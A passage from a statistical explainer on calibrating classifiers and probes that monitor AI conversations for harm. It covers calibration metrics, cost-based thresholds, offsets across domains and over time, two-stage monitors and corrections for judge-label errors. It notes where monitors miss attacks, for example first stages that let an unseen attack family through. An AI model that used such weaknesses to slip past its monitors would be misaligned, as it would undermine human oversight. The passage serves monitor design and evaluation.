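$$C_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(y_j - s_j), \qquad C_0 = 0.$$

If we plot $C_k$ against $k/N$, the line rises where the classifier underestimates risk and falls where it overestimates it. The slope gives the difference between actual and predicted risk, so a calibrated classifier gives a roughly flat line. The Kuiper statistic is the highest value of $C_k$ minus the lowest. It equals the largest total error over any unbroken range of scores, divided by the total number of items.

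For the ten messages, $C_k$ falls to its minimum of −0.012 after the second message and ends at its maximum of 0.140, so the Kuiper statistic is 0.152. Chance also moves the line of a perfectly calibrated classifier. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues show that, for large samples, the expected Kuiper statistic under perfect calibration is about 1.6 times the standard deviation of $C_N$. Here that is 1.6 × 0.127, or about 0.20, so 0.152 is smaller than chance alone would typically produce. *Calibration of P-values for calibration and for deviation of a subpopulation (2022)* explains how to convert such statistics into significance levels.

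Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues recommend cumulative statistics as standard practice, and *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) follows their advice. The main advantage of these statistics is that they have no bins to adjust, and the contribution from chance shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. But the Kuiper statistic can be smaller than the average gap. For the line $0.05 + 0.85s$, it is 0.033 with unlimited data, while the average gap is 0.042, because the statistic covers only the range where the classifier overestimates risk. It is better suited to testing for miscalibration than to describing how far off a typical score is.

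### An estimate that errs on the low side

Binned estimates are too high partly because they use the same labels twice, first to find the observed share and then to measure its distance from the prediction. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, avoid this by splitting the test set into five parts. They fit a recalibration map to four parts and use it on the fifth only to decide whether each predicted risk is too low or too high. With two classes, the estimate is

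$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i\,(y_i - s_i),$$

where $d_i$ is +1 if the map moves the predicted risk up and −1 if it moves it down. If the map has the right direction everywhere, the expected value is the true average gap. Every wrong direction lowers it, so on average the estimate can't exceed the true error. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, it averages zero before negative results are replaced by zero.

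The method works if the map moves each score in the correct direction, even if it moves the score by the wrong amount. The correct direction is hard to find where the classifier is nearly calibrated, but mistakes there have little effect on the estimate. If the map moves every score up, the estimate is the average of $y_i - s_i$, the mean gap between label and score.

Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators of calibration error on 176 two-class classifiers. They fitted a calibration curve to each classifier's real outcomes and drew new labels from it, so that the true error was known. Most estimators that used the same labels twice overestimated the average absolute gap in 69% to 98% of the trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the V-ECE variants. The median V-ECE estimate was 84% of the true error.

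Lower bias didn't always make V-ECE more accurate. On the same measure, its default version was statistically tied with ordinary ECE using 15 equal-count bins. Most of the classifiers were already well calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012, and the smallest test set had 915 items. The results therefore provide little evidence about a test set of 86 items, where each fifth would contain only about 17.

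### Bands and confidence intervals

A calibration plot is much easier to judge if it includes a consistency band, which shows how much the curve would vary by chance if the predicted risks were correct. To draw the band, we generate new labels from the predicted risks, so that an item with a predicted risk of 0.3 has a 30% chance of being positive, and draw the curve for these labels. We repeat this a thousand times and mark the range that contains 90% of the curves at each score. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) describes this as the range we expect to see under a calibrated forecast.

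A consistency band lies around the diagonal, while a confidence band lies around the estimated curve and shows where the true curve could be. A developer can use the consistency band to check for any evidence of miscalibration, and the confidence band to see how large the miscalibration could be.

A 90% band usually applies to one score at a time. If a binned plot has ten points, a perfectly calibrated classifier has about a 65% chance that at least one point lies outside its band. The band calculation also assumes that items are independent. Ten messages from the same conversation provide less information than ten from different conversations, so the true band would be wider.

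Putting an interval around ECE itself is harder. Many researchers use the bootstrap, which means repeatedly drawing a new test set of the same size from the existing items, with repeats allowed, and recomputing ECE each time. But resampling adds to the noise already in the labels and roughly doubles the variance of each gap. For a perfectly calibrated classifier with 86 items and ten bins, the recomputed values would average about 0.15, which is further from the true value of zero than the original 0.11.

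Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, found that bootstrap intervals contain the true value less often than they should, especially when the calibration error is small. They derive an interval for squared ECE instead. The ordinary squared gap in a bin includes the square of each item's error, which is positive even for a perfectly calibrated classifier. Their estimate uses only products of errors from different items, so its expected value is zero for a perfectly calibrated classifier. In the middle bin of the ten messages, the ordinary squared gap is 0.01 and their estimate is −0.07, so the bin provides no evidence of miscalibration.

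A confidence interval for squared ECE can include zero, and a developer could then argue that the available data don't distinguish the model from a calibrated one. This argument is easiest to make with a tiny test set, where almost any interval includes zero. The upper end of the interval matters more. An upper limit of 0.01, for example, still allows a root-mean-square calibration gap of 0.1.

### Testing the mean gap

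If the question is only whether the classifier has an offset, we don't need a curve. We can compare the number of positive items with the sum of the predicted risks:

$$z = \frac{\sum_i (y_i - s_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i s_i(1-s_i)}}.$$

The denominator is the standard deviation that chance would produce if every predicted risk were correct. It follows from the variance that Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues derive for the last value of the cumulative sum. A value of $z$ above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

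Five of the ten messages are positive, and the predicted risks add up to 3.6. The difference of 1.4 has a standard deviation of 1.27, so $z$ is 1.1. All three points lie above the diagonal, but a perfectly calibrated classifier would have a mean gap at least this large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time.

The test is much more sensitive to an offset than ECE is, because it keeps the sign of the errors and combines all the items. With evenly spread scores, the standard error of the mean gap is 0.044 for 86 items, so the gap must exceed about 0.09 to be significant. For 2,984 items, the standard error is 0.0075 and the threshold is about 0.015. The test needs about 3,300 items to detect an offset of 0.02 four times out of five. Roelofs and colleagues found that a test based on ECE needs more than 10,000 items to detect a calibration error of 2%, and that with fewer than 500 it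 reliably detects only errors above 10%.

However, the mean gap can miss every other kind of error. A classifier that overestimates low risks and underestimates high ones by the same amount has a mean gap of zero. A theorem in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel, 2020) implies that the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy never exceeds the calibration error. The same reasoning applies to predicted risk, so the size of the mean gap is a lower limit on the calibration error. If ECE is much larger than both the mean gap and the value expected by chance, the curve probably crosses the diagonal, and the Kuiper statistic or a consistency band can show where.

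The formula needs a correction for test sets with a fixed share of positives, such as the balanced ones that McKenzie and colleagues built, because balancing removes the random variation in the number of positives. For a calibrated classifier with evenly spread scores, the correction lowers the standard error with 86 items from 0.044 to about 0.025. A mean predicted risk of 0.42 on a half-positive test set would then be significant, with $z$ = 3.1 instead of 1.8. The overall mean of the predicted risks and their spread within each class would be enough to test each of McKenzie and colleagues' datasets for an offset.

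### More judge labels and the same judge

Judge labels cost about $0.001 each in Hakimi and colleagues' study, so 100,000 would cost about $100. That many labels almost eliminate chance error, but every formula above assumes the labels are correct, so the resulting intervals don't account for the judge's mistakes.

Take the judge behind the line $0.05 + 0.85s$ again, and a classifier with evenly spread scores that is perfectly calibrated to the true labels. Half of the items are truly positive, but the judge labels only 47.5% positive, so the measured mean gap is −0.025 on average, while the true one is zero. These are typical 95% intervals:

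| Judge labels | Interval for the mean gap |
|---|---|
| 86 | −0.117 to +0.067 |
| 2,984 | −0.041 to −0.009 |
| 100,000 | −0.028 to −0.022 |

Only the widest interval contains the true value. With 100,000 labels, a developer would conclude very confidently that the classifier overestimates risk by about 2.5 percentage points. The interval is accurate for the judge's labels, but with more than about 300 labels, the judge's error is larger than the standard error.

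## What an offset in predicted risk does to a monitor

Whether an offset harms a monitor depends on whether its decisions need correct predicted risks or only the order of the items. The table applies to a uniform offset, which multiplies every item's odds by the same factor. Equivalently, it adds the same constant to every item's log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds).

| Decision | What it relies on | Effect of a uniform offset |
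|---|---|---|
| Flag when the expected cost of ignoring an item is higher than the cost of a false alarm | Predicted risk | The monitor flags too few or too many |
| Forecast how many harmful conversations reviewers will see | Predicted risk | The forecast is too low or too high |
| Average the score with another model's score | Both scores being on the same scale | Some items change places |
| Review the highest-scoring 1% | Order | None |
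| Flag above a score that 1% of harmless items exceed | Order and correctly labelled harmless items | None |

### The threshold that follows from costs

Comparing the expected losses from flagging and ignoring a message gave a threshold of 0.2 in the first section, where a miss cost four times as much as a false alarm. In general, if a false alarm costs $C_{FA}$ and a miss costs $C_{miss}$, flagging a conversation with risk $p$ is cheaper when

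$$p > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA}+C_{miss}}.$$

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should flag conversations above a risk threshold of 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10, including some that are almost 90% likely to be harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the similar example of a bank refusing a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

Elkan also warns that it is easy to measure costs from inconsistent baselines. In a well-known table of credit costs, refusing a loan to a good customer costs 1 and refusing one to a bad customer costs 0, although the bank keeps the same cash in both cases. A monitor's developer could make the same mistake by forgetting that harmful conversations also take time to review. Suppose each review costs 1 and prevents all the harm, while a harmful conversation that nobody reviews costs 10. Flagging a conversation always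 costs 1, and ignoring one that has probability $p$ of being harmful costs $10p$ on average, so the two are equal at a threshold of 0.10. A miss is nine times as costly as a false alarm, rather than ten, because catching the harm would have required a review.

Errors can also do more harm on some items than on others. A monitor might use a threshold of 0.10 for insults and 0.01 for weapons requests, where a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. Ranking all items by risk can't replace these thresholds, because the monitor should flag a weapons request with a risk of 0.05 but pass an insult with the same risk.

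### Risk underestimated by one unit of log-odds

Suppose the classifier underestimates the log-odds of every conversation by 1, as in the earlier example of a drop in raw scores, so that the real odds are about 2.7 times the reported ones. A reported risk of 0.10 has odds of 1/9, or 0.111. Multiplying by 2.7 gives odds of 0.302, which is a real risk of 0.23. With the threshold still at 0.10, the monitor fails to flag conversations with a real risk between 0.10 and 0.23, although it should flag them given how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. To flag at a real risk of 0.10, the developer would have to lower the threshold to about 0.04. Leaving it at 0.10 treats a miss as only 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

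A thousand conversations with a reported risk of 0.05 should contain 50 harmful ones, but with this offset they contain about 125. Suppose each missed harmful conversation counts as a loss of 9 and each false alarm as a loss of 1. Based on the reported risk, ignoring all the conversations gives an expected loss of 50 × 9 = 450 and flagging them all gives 950, so ignoring them looks right. The actual losses are about 1,125 for ignoring them and 875 for flagging them, so flagging them is better.

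### The same offset with the sign reversed

If the classifier overestimates the log-odds by 1 instead, a reported 0.10 is a real 0.04. The monitor then flags conversations with real risks between 4% and 10%, which aren't worth a review. To compare the two directions, take 10,000 conversations in five groups:

| Real risk | Conversations | Harmful | Reported risk if underestimated | Reported risk if overestimated |
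|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8,000 | 80 | 0.004 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 0.15 | 600 | 90 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 0.40 | 300 | 120 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 80 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

With a threshold of 0.10 and a miss costing nine false alarms, the results are:

| Scores | Flagged | Harmful ones found | False alarms | Misses | Total cost | Harmful ones forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
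| Correct | 1,000 | 290 | 710 | 130 | 1,880 | 420 |
| Underestimated | 400 | 200 | 200 | 220 | 2,180 | 204 |
| Overestimated | 2,000 | 340 | 1,660 | 80 | 2,380 | 818 |

At five minutes per review, the monitor with correct scores requires 83 hours of review and the one that overestimates risk requires 167. In the additional 83 hours, reviewers find 50 more harmful conversations, or one every 100 minutes, compared with one every 17 minutes in the first thousand reviews.

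The whole increase in loss comes from the conversations at 0.15 when the classifier underestimates risk and from those at 0.05 when it overestimates. The monitor treats all the others correctly despite their wrong scores. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models*, on medical risk models, likewise finds that miscalibration matters most for risks close to the treatment threshold. A monitor with few conversations near its threshold could therefore tolerate a fairly large offset, although its volume forecasts would still be wrong.

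Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, gives two checks for whether a model is worth using at a given cost-based threshold. The model is better than flagging nothing if the share of positives among flagged items is above the threshold, and better than flagging everything if the share among unflagged items is below it. Both monitors with an offset pass. Even for the one that overestimates risk, 17% of flagged conversations are harmful, well above the 10% threshold, and only 1% of unflagged ones are. But the two monitors' costs are 16% and 27% higher than they need to be, so a monitor can pass both checks and still have an offset well worth correcting. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, make the same point about clinical models and count such miscalibration as harmful.

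A monitor with a larger overestimate would fail the first check. If the classifier multiplied all odds by slightly more than 11, even the conversations with a real risk of 0.01 would cross the threshold. The monitor would flag all 10,000 conversations, of which only 4.2% are harmful, and it would be better to switch it off. Errors of that size occur in practice. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a study of coronary aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease, trained a model on data with extra copies of the rare positive cases, and the model predicted about 18 times as many aneurysms as occurred. Shifting all the log-odds by one constant brought the predicted total into line with the observed total.

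### Thresholds based on order

A team that can review 100 conversations a day can take the 100 with the highest scores, and a uniform offset doesn't change which conversations those are. But the offset scores don't help the team decide whether 100 is the right number, since that depends on the real risk of the hundredth conversation.

Another approach is to fix the false-positive rate. *Escalate or Close (2026)* tests systems that screen web requests with a fast model and pass suspicious ones to a slower, more thorough examination. The researchers set the threshold so that 5% of harmless calibration requests would go to the slow examination. On harmless test requests, the share was between 4.2% and 5.5%. If an offset raised every score by the same amount on the log-odds scale, the threshold would rise by that amount too, and the same requests would go to the slow examination.

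A fixed false-positive rate also makes the cost of checking harmless traffic predictable. At a 5% rate, the slow stage costs more overall than the fast stage once one slow examination costs more than 20 calls to the fast model. At 1%, the threshold is 100 calls.

This approach needs items that are known to be harmless, so it can fail when a judge supplies the labels. The judge from the rare-positives example wrongly labels 4,950 of 99,000 harmless messages as harmful, which removes them from the sample that the developer uses to set the threshold. If the classifier shares the judge's mistakes, those 4,950 are likely to be among its highest-scoring harmless messages. A threshold that flags 1% of the remaining messages could then flag nearly 6% of all harmless messages.

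With labels for both classes, the developer can instead try every threshold and keep the one with the lowest total cost. Elkan recommends setting the threshold empirically for naive Bayes classifiers, which tend to rank items correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The probabilities needn't be correct, because the search finds the reported score that corresponds to the right actual risk.

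### How the Gemini probes get their threshold

Kramár and colleagues use this kind of search for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates on validation data. The weights are 50 for false positives on ordinary requests, 5 for misses, and 2 for false positives on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. Their overview of the datasets lists validation portions only for ordinary requests and short attack prompts, so the weight of 2 would affect the comparison of probes but not the threshold. Their findings informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini, though those probes may use different thresholds.

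The weights count a percentage point of false alarms ten times as heavily as a percentage point of misses. This doesn't make one false alarm ten times as bad as one miss, because attacks are rare and a percentage point of misses is far fewer requests than a percentage point of false alarms. To minimise the weighted sum, the probe should flag a request if its score is at least ten times as common among attacks as among ordinary requests. By Bayes' rule, the true odds that a request at the threshold is an attack are then $10\,\pi/(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the base rate of attacks.

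| Share of attacks in traffic | Real risk at the threshold | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 100 |

If 1% of requests are attacks, the weights give almost the same threshold as treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm. If only 0.1% are attacks, the same weights treat a miss as a hundred times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who puts weights on error rates therefore needs a rough idea of the base rate to know what trade-off the weights represent.

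Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes missed too many attacks. For the probe they selected, this change raised the reported false-positive rate on ordinary short requests from 0.2% to 0.7% and lowered the miss rate on short attack prompts from 16.7% to 8.6%. They also tried a hard limit on the false-positive rate but found it confusing because the metric jumped at the limit.

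### One threshold for several domains

All of these methods can fail when the offset differs between kinds of conversation. McKenzie and colleagues' probes, for instance, gave many false positives on social-media posts and missed many high-stakes conversations involving software tools.

To see how much this can matter, assume that the log-odds scores of harmful conversations are normally distributed around +2 and those of harmless ones around −2, both with a standard deviation of 2. A classifier with these scores is perfectly calibrated when half of the conversations are harmful. Its AUROC is 0.92, about the same as the attention probe's average. Set the threshold to give a false-positive rate of 10%, which puts it at a predicted risk of 0.64. Then apply it to two other domains where the scores are shifted by 1:

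| Domain | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| No offset | 10% | 24% |
| Risk underestimated by 1 | 4% | 41% |
| Risk overestimated by 1 | 22% | 11% |

The classifier ranks conversations within each domain as well as before. But the share of harmful conversations the monitor misses is almost four times as high in the domain where the classifier underestimates risk as in the one where it overestimates risk. The overall AUROC for an equal mix of the two shifted domains falls only slightly, from 0.92 to 0.90.

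The Gemini probes show how much error rates can differ with a real threshold. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests, 1.2% of ordinary requests embedded in very long texts, and 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions. The last figure could be high even without an offset, because questions about past attacks look more like attacks. A perfectly calibrated probe would therefore also give them higher risks and produce more false alarms. Comparing predicted and observed risk within each domain would distinguish the two explanations, which error rates alone can't do.

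Another design, using a single threshold, flagged 1.1% of ordinary short requests and 82% of ordinary long ones. Its score depends on the highest-scoring tokens in the text, and a longer text has more chances to contain a high-scoring token, so length alone probably raised the scores. According to the researchers' overview, the validation data contained no long texts, so the threshold search couldn't account for them.

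Comparing two monitors is easier than judging either one. In *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models*, poor calibration in particular groups of patients reduced the benefit of each model but had little effect on the difference between models with similar miscalibration. Two probes trained on the same judge's labels may likewise share similar offsets in each domain. A benchmark could then show which probe is better, even if both work badly on medical reports at the chosen threshold.

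A separate threshold for each domain removes the problem if the monitor can recognise the domain and the developer has enough labelled items from it. If the scores are calibrated within every domain and each type of error is equally serious everywhere, a single threshold based on how serious those errors are is enough. Miss rates may still differ between domains, because harmful conversations are more common or easier to recognise in some than in others.

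### When the offset changes over time

A threshold that was right at launch can become wrong if, for example, a developer retrains the classifier on labels from a new judge. Suppose the new judge is stricter and the retrained classifier doubles the predicted odds for every input. In the domain with no offset, the old threshold then gives a false-positive rate of 17.5% instead of 10%, and a miss rate of 14% instead of 24%. The ranking hasn't changed, so a developer who checks only AUROC before deploying the new version wouldn't notice the shift in error rates.

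Developers who use someone else's classifier may not control when this happens. OpenAI offers a free service that scores texts and images for hate, violence, self-harm and other categories. OpenAI says in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* that it calibrated the scores to reflect how likely the content is to match the category. Its guide, *Moderation*, says developers can use the results to filter content, send requests for review or act against accounts. An unofficial copy of the guide stored in May 2026 adds that OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service, so custom rules that rely on the scores may need recalibration. A developer whose application blocks content scoring above 0.8 could therefore see a different share blocked after an upgrade.

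New traffic can have a similar effect, as when users start pasting in longer documents or a product launches in another country. If the monitor flags the top 1% of recent scores, its threshold adjusts to any uniform shift, but also to a real increase in harm. If a service has 10,000 conversations a day and the harmful ones rise from 50 to 500, the monitor still flags 100. With a fixed score threshold, the number of flags would rise, which would be a reason to investigate. Someone would then have to read a sample to tell whether the users or the scores had changed.

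### Sending the middle scores to a larger model

A two-stage monitor needs a rule for which conversations its first classifier passes to a larger model. McKenzie and colleagues rank all conversations by probe score and send the middle $k$% to the larger model. With $k$ = 10, these are the conversations between the 45th and 55th percentiles. The final score is the average of the two models' scores for these conversations and the probe's score alone for the rest.

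The aim is to use the larger model on the inputs where the probe is most likely to be wrong. For a calibrated probe, those are the inputs with a predicted risk of 0.5. If the probe underestimates the log-odds by 1, a predicted risk of 0.5 corresponds to an actual risk of 0.73, and inputs with an actual risk of 0.5 get a predicted risk of 0.27. McKenzie and colleagues reason that a deployed system can track its recent scores but won't have the correct labels, so they use the median score to estimate the point of greatest uncertainty.

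This works on their test sets because half of the conversations in each are high-stakes. If the probe ranks well, most low-stakes conversations score below the median and most high-stakes ones above it, with the difficult cases near it. In the normal model used for the domains, a conversation at the median score has a real risk of exactly 0.5 regardless of the uniform offset, and the middle tenth of the scores covers real risks from about 0.40 to 0.60.

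The result is very different if only 1% of conversations are harmful. Half of all conversations are still below the median, but now nearly all of those above it are harmless too. With the same score distributions, the median conversation has a real risk of about 0.14%. These are the results for 10,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful, when the larger model can read 1,000:

| Conversations sent to the larger model | Harmful ones among them |
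|---|---|
| The middle 10% | 1 or 2 |
| The top 10% | about 75 |

Conversations with a real risk above 0.10 make up the top 1.8% of scores. If the monitor sent the conversations ranked closest to the median to the larger model, it would have to send more than 96% of its traffic to include them. Medical data with rare outcomes show the same pattern. *Developing and Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm* reports a model that predicts which patients will develop opioid use disorder. In its data, 0.53% of patients did. The cutoff for the top tenth of patients was a predicted risk of 0.009, so the median was lower.

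McKenzie and colleagues advise against using the median rule in deployment, for a different reason. In their experiment, the monitor only decides whether a conversation is high-stakes. In a real system, a high-stakes label would be a reason to look more closely, so the highest-scoring conversations would need the larger model most.

The averaging step also brings back the effect of the offset. McKenzie and colleagues note that averaging assumes the two scores have comparable scales. Suppose the probe underestimates the log-odds by 1 and the larger model is calibrated. A conversation with a real risk of 0.50 gets 0.27 from the probe and 0.50 from the larger model, for an average of 0.38. Another conversation, with a real risk of 0.61, is just outside the middle tenth and keeps its probe score of 0.37. The riskier conversation now ranks lower, although either model alone would have ranked the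 two correctly. Even so, averaging was the most consistent of the methods they tried, perhaps because the two models make different mistakes and combining them corrects more errors than it causes.

*Escalate or Close* instead passes on the highest-ranked requests. In one version, a first stage that needs very little compute sends the highest-scoring 20% of web requests to a better model called Jev, which decides what goes to the slow examination. This avoids most calls to Jev, but an attack that the first stage ranks too low never reaches it. For one family of attacks left out of training, Jev alone escalated 99%. The share fell to 19% with a first stage based on short character or word sequences, and to 79% with one based on ModernBERT, a small language model. A uniform offset in the first stage's scores would not have changed these figures, because only the order of the scores matters.

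Kramár and colleagues use labelled data to set both ends of the range that goes to the larger model. The simpler of their two methods sends the larger model everything within a fixed distance of the probe's decision threshold. Because that threshold reflects the weights on misses and false alarms, the range covers the hardest decisions, wherever they fall in the ranking.

Their other method moves the two ends independently. It first sends every validation example to the larger model. The probe then takes over examples from the bottom of the ranking, which it classifies as harmless, and from the top, which it classifies as harmful. At each step, the method chooses the end where the probe adds the least error for each call saved. Some steps even reduce the error, because the probe is right where the larger model is wrong. A combination of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower test error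 than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost, though with the wide error bars mentioned earlier.

If a uniform offset is already present when the developer sets the two thresholds, both thresholds would shift along with the scores, and the same conversations would go to the larger model. If the offset appears later, the thresholds no longer select the same conversations. When scores drop, some harmful conversations that would have gone to the larger model fall below the lower threshold, and the system treats them as harmless without further review.

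## Correcting calibration with a small set of human labels

Most developers can't afford human labels for a whole test set, but a few hundred are often enough to measure and correct for a judge's errors. 500 human labels cost about $42 at the price Hakimi and colleagues paid. The corrections below treat the human label as the true label, so developers need a rule for settling disagreements between annotators.

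### Two ways to correct a rate

Suppose a judge labels a share $\hat p$ of some items positive, and we want to know the share $\theta$ that people would label positive. Misclassification correction, also known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator after a 1978 paper on disease screening, inverts the formula that links the judge's rate to the true one:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}{\mathrm{Se} + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}$$

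Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which the developer estimates by running the judge on human-labelled items. In the rare-positives example, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and it marked 5.85% of messages as harmful. The formula gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85 = 0.01, which is the true share of harmful messages.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method from 2023, doesn't separate the two kinds of error. It takes the mean difference between the judge's label $\hat y_j$ and the human label $y_j$ on $m$ human-labelled items, and subtracts it from the judge's rate on the other items:

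$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{PPI}} = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat y_j - y_j)$$

PPI works whatever mistakes the judge makes, as long as the human-labelled items are a random sample of the population we want to measure. Misclassification correction allows the human-labelled set and the test set to have different base rates, but the judge must have the same sensitivity and specificity on both. Suppose the human labels come from a balanced set, where people mark 50% of messages as harmful and the same judge marks 47.5%. PPI would add 2.5 points to the judge's 5.85% and report 8.35%, even further from the true 1%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of mismatch in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, keeping the true rate in the test set at 50% and varying it in the human-labelled set from 25% to 75%. Of the five estimators they compared, only misclassification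 correction stayed unbiased.

The weakness of misclassification correction is that it divides by Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth. A small J magnifies every error in the numerator. If J is 0.2, an error of 2 percentage points in the judge's rate becomes an error of 10 points in the result. When positives are rare, small errors in specificity matter even with a good judge. In the example above, estimating specificity as 0.94 instead of 0.95 gives a harmful share of −0.2%, and estimating it as 0.96 gives 2.2%. Estimating specificity with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 475 human-labelled harmless messages.

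### One bin, with numbers

For example, one bin of a calibration curve might contain 200 items, of which the judge labels 30% positive. The judge and people both label another 40 items from the same bin. The judge labels 12 of them positive and people label 18 positive, because the judge missed 7 positives and wrongly flagged one negative. The mean difference between the judge's labels and the human labels is (12 − 18)/40 = −0.15. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) subtracts this difference from the judge's share, which raises the estimated share of positives from 0.30 to 0.45.

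The variance of this estimate has two parts. The judge's rate contributes 0.3 × 0.7/200 = 0.00105. The differences have a mean square of 8/40 = 0.20 and a variance of 0.20 − 0.15² = 0.1775, which contributes 0.1775/40 = 0.00444. The standard error is the square root of the sum, about 0.074. But the 40 human labels alone also give 0.45, with a standard error of 0.079.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Human labels needed for the same precision |
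|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.45 | 0.079 | 40 |
| PPI | 0.45 | 0.074 | 45 |
| Tuned PPI | 0.45 | 0.065 | 58 |
| Misclassification correction | 0.45 | 0.116 | 18 |

With PPI, the 200 judge labels reduce the standard error about as much as five more human labels would. More judge labels would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would only lower it to 0.067. A better judge would help much more. If it disagreed with people on 2 of the 40 items, once in each direction, and also labelled 45% of the 200 items positive, the standard error would be 0.050, about the same as from 100 human labels alone.

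Tuned PPI, or PPI++, starts from the average human label and uses only part of the judge's information:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{PPI++}} = \bar y + \lambda\,(\hat p - \hat p_{\mathrm{h}})$$

Here $\bar y$ is the share of positive human labels, and $\hat p_{\mathrm{h}}$ is the judge's rate on the same items. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary PPI, and setting $\lambda = 0$ uses only the human labels. The best $\lambda$ in this bin is about 0.56. As the judge gets worse, the best $\lambda$ approaches zero and the estimate approaches $\bar y$, whereas misclassification correction divides by a smaller and smaller number.

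The ranking in the table also holds more generally. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that PPI has lower variance than misclassification correction in large samples. They also show that no method that gets only yes-or-no labels from the judge can be more precise than PPI++ with the best $\lambda$. Both results assume that the human-labelled items are a random sample.

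When positives are rare, ordinary PPI can give a noisier estimate than the human labels alone. At a base rate of 1%, the judge in the rare-positives example disagrees with people on about 5% of messages, so the differences between its labels and theirs have nearly five times the variance of the human labels. Tuned PPI avoids this problem, but it lowers the variance of the estimate by at most 13% compared with using only the human labels.

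PPI is more promising for balanced test sets like McKenzie and colleagues' because human annotators disagreed with GPT-4o on only 13% of labels in that work. With 100 randomly chosen human labels for one dataset, PPI could estimate the share of examples that people consider high-stakes to within about 7 percentage points, compared with 10 using the human labels alone. That would considerably narrow the current range of 37% to 63%.

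### How the corrections perform in tests

A correction should come with a confidence interval that contains the true rate as often as its stated level. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, using 1,000 judge-labelled and 200 human-labelled items. Over 10,000 runs at each of 21 true rates, their 95% intervals for misclassification correction contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals based only on the judge's labels almost never contained it, except near the rate at which the judge's false positives and false negatives cancel.

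They repeated the test on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two chatbots' answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers, and they used a tenth of the human votes for the correction. The intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value in 95% to 99% of the trials, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

Lee and colleagues assessed seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and misclassification correction would not have been more precise than averaging the human votes for any of them. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, it would have been more precise for GPT-4.1-mini. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the correction to be worthwhile at a base rate of 50%, even with unlimited judge labels. If both are 95%, the correction is worthwhile only at base rates between about 6% and 94%, which excludes most monitors of rare harms.

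Developers need fewer human labels if they estimate the judge's error rates once and reuse them, but the judge may be less reliable on some models' answers than on others'. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. Mistral Large, acting as the judge, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but a single correction shared by both models made it appear 33 points less accurate (95% interval, 19 to 49 points). PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 15 points.

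A shared correction can also mislead when the judge seems equally reliable on both models. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero for both of Fiedler's judges. The two models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 points, but the shared correction gave statistically significant differences of 6 and 9 points in the wrong direction.

Some judges give a continuous score, which is more informative than a yes or no. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) use isotonic regression to convert the judge's score $S$ into an expected reference score $f(S)$, then average $f(S)$ over all responses. Before using the same conversion for another model or prompt, they check on a small sample whether the reference scores and $f(S)$ have the same average. If the averages differ, the developer should refit the conversion or not report an absolute value.

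Landesberg and Narayan tested this on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five configurations of models and prompts. Confidence intervals from the raw judge scores never contained the reference average in 50 runs, while the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time. The check also flagged a deliberately unhelpful configuration, whose converted scores were 0.31 too high on average. But the reference scores came from GPT-5, so the test shows that a cheap judge can reproduce a stronger model's averages, but not necessarily human averages.

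Converting the score can also make PPI estimates more precise. Van der Laan and van der Laan (2026) prove in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* that no order-preserving conversion has a smaller large-sample variance than isotonic regression.

### From an average to a whole curve

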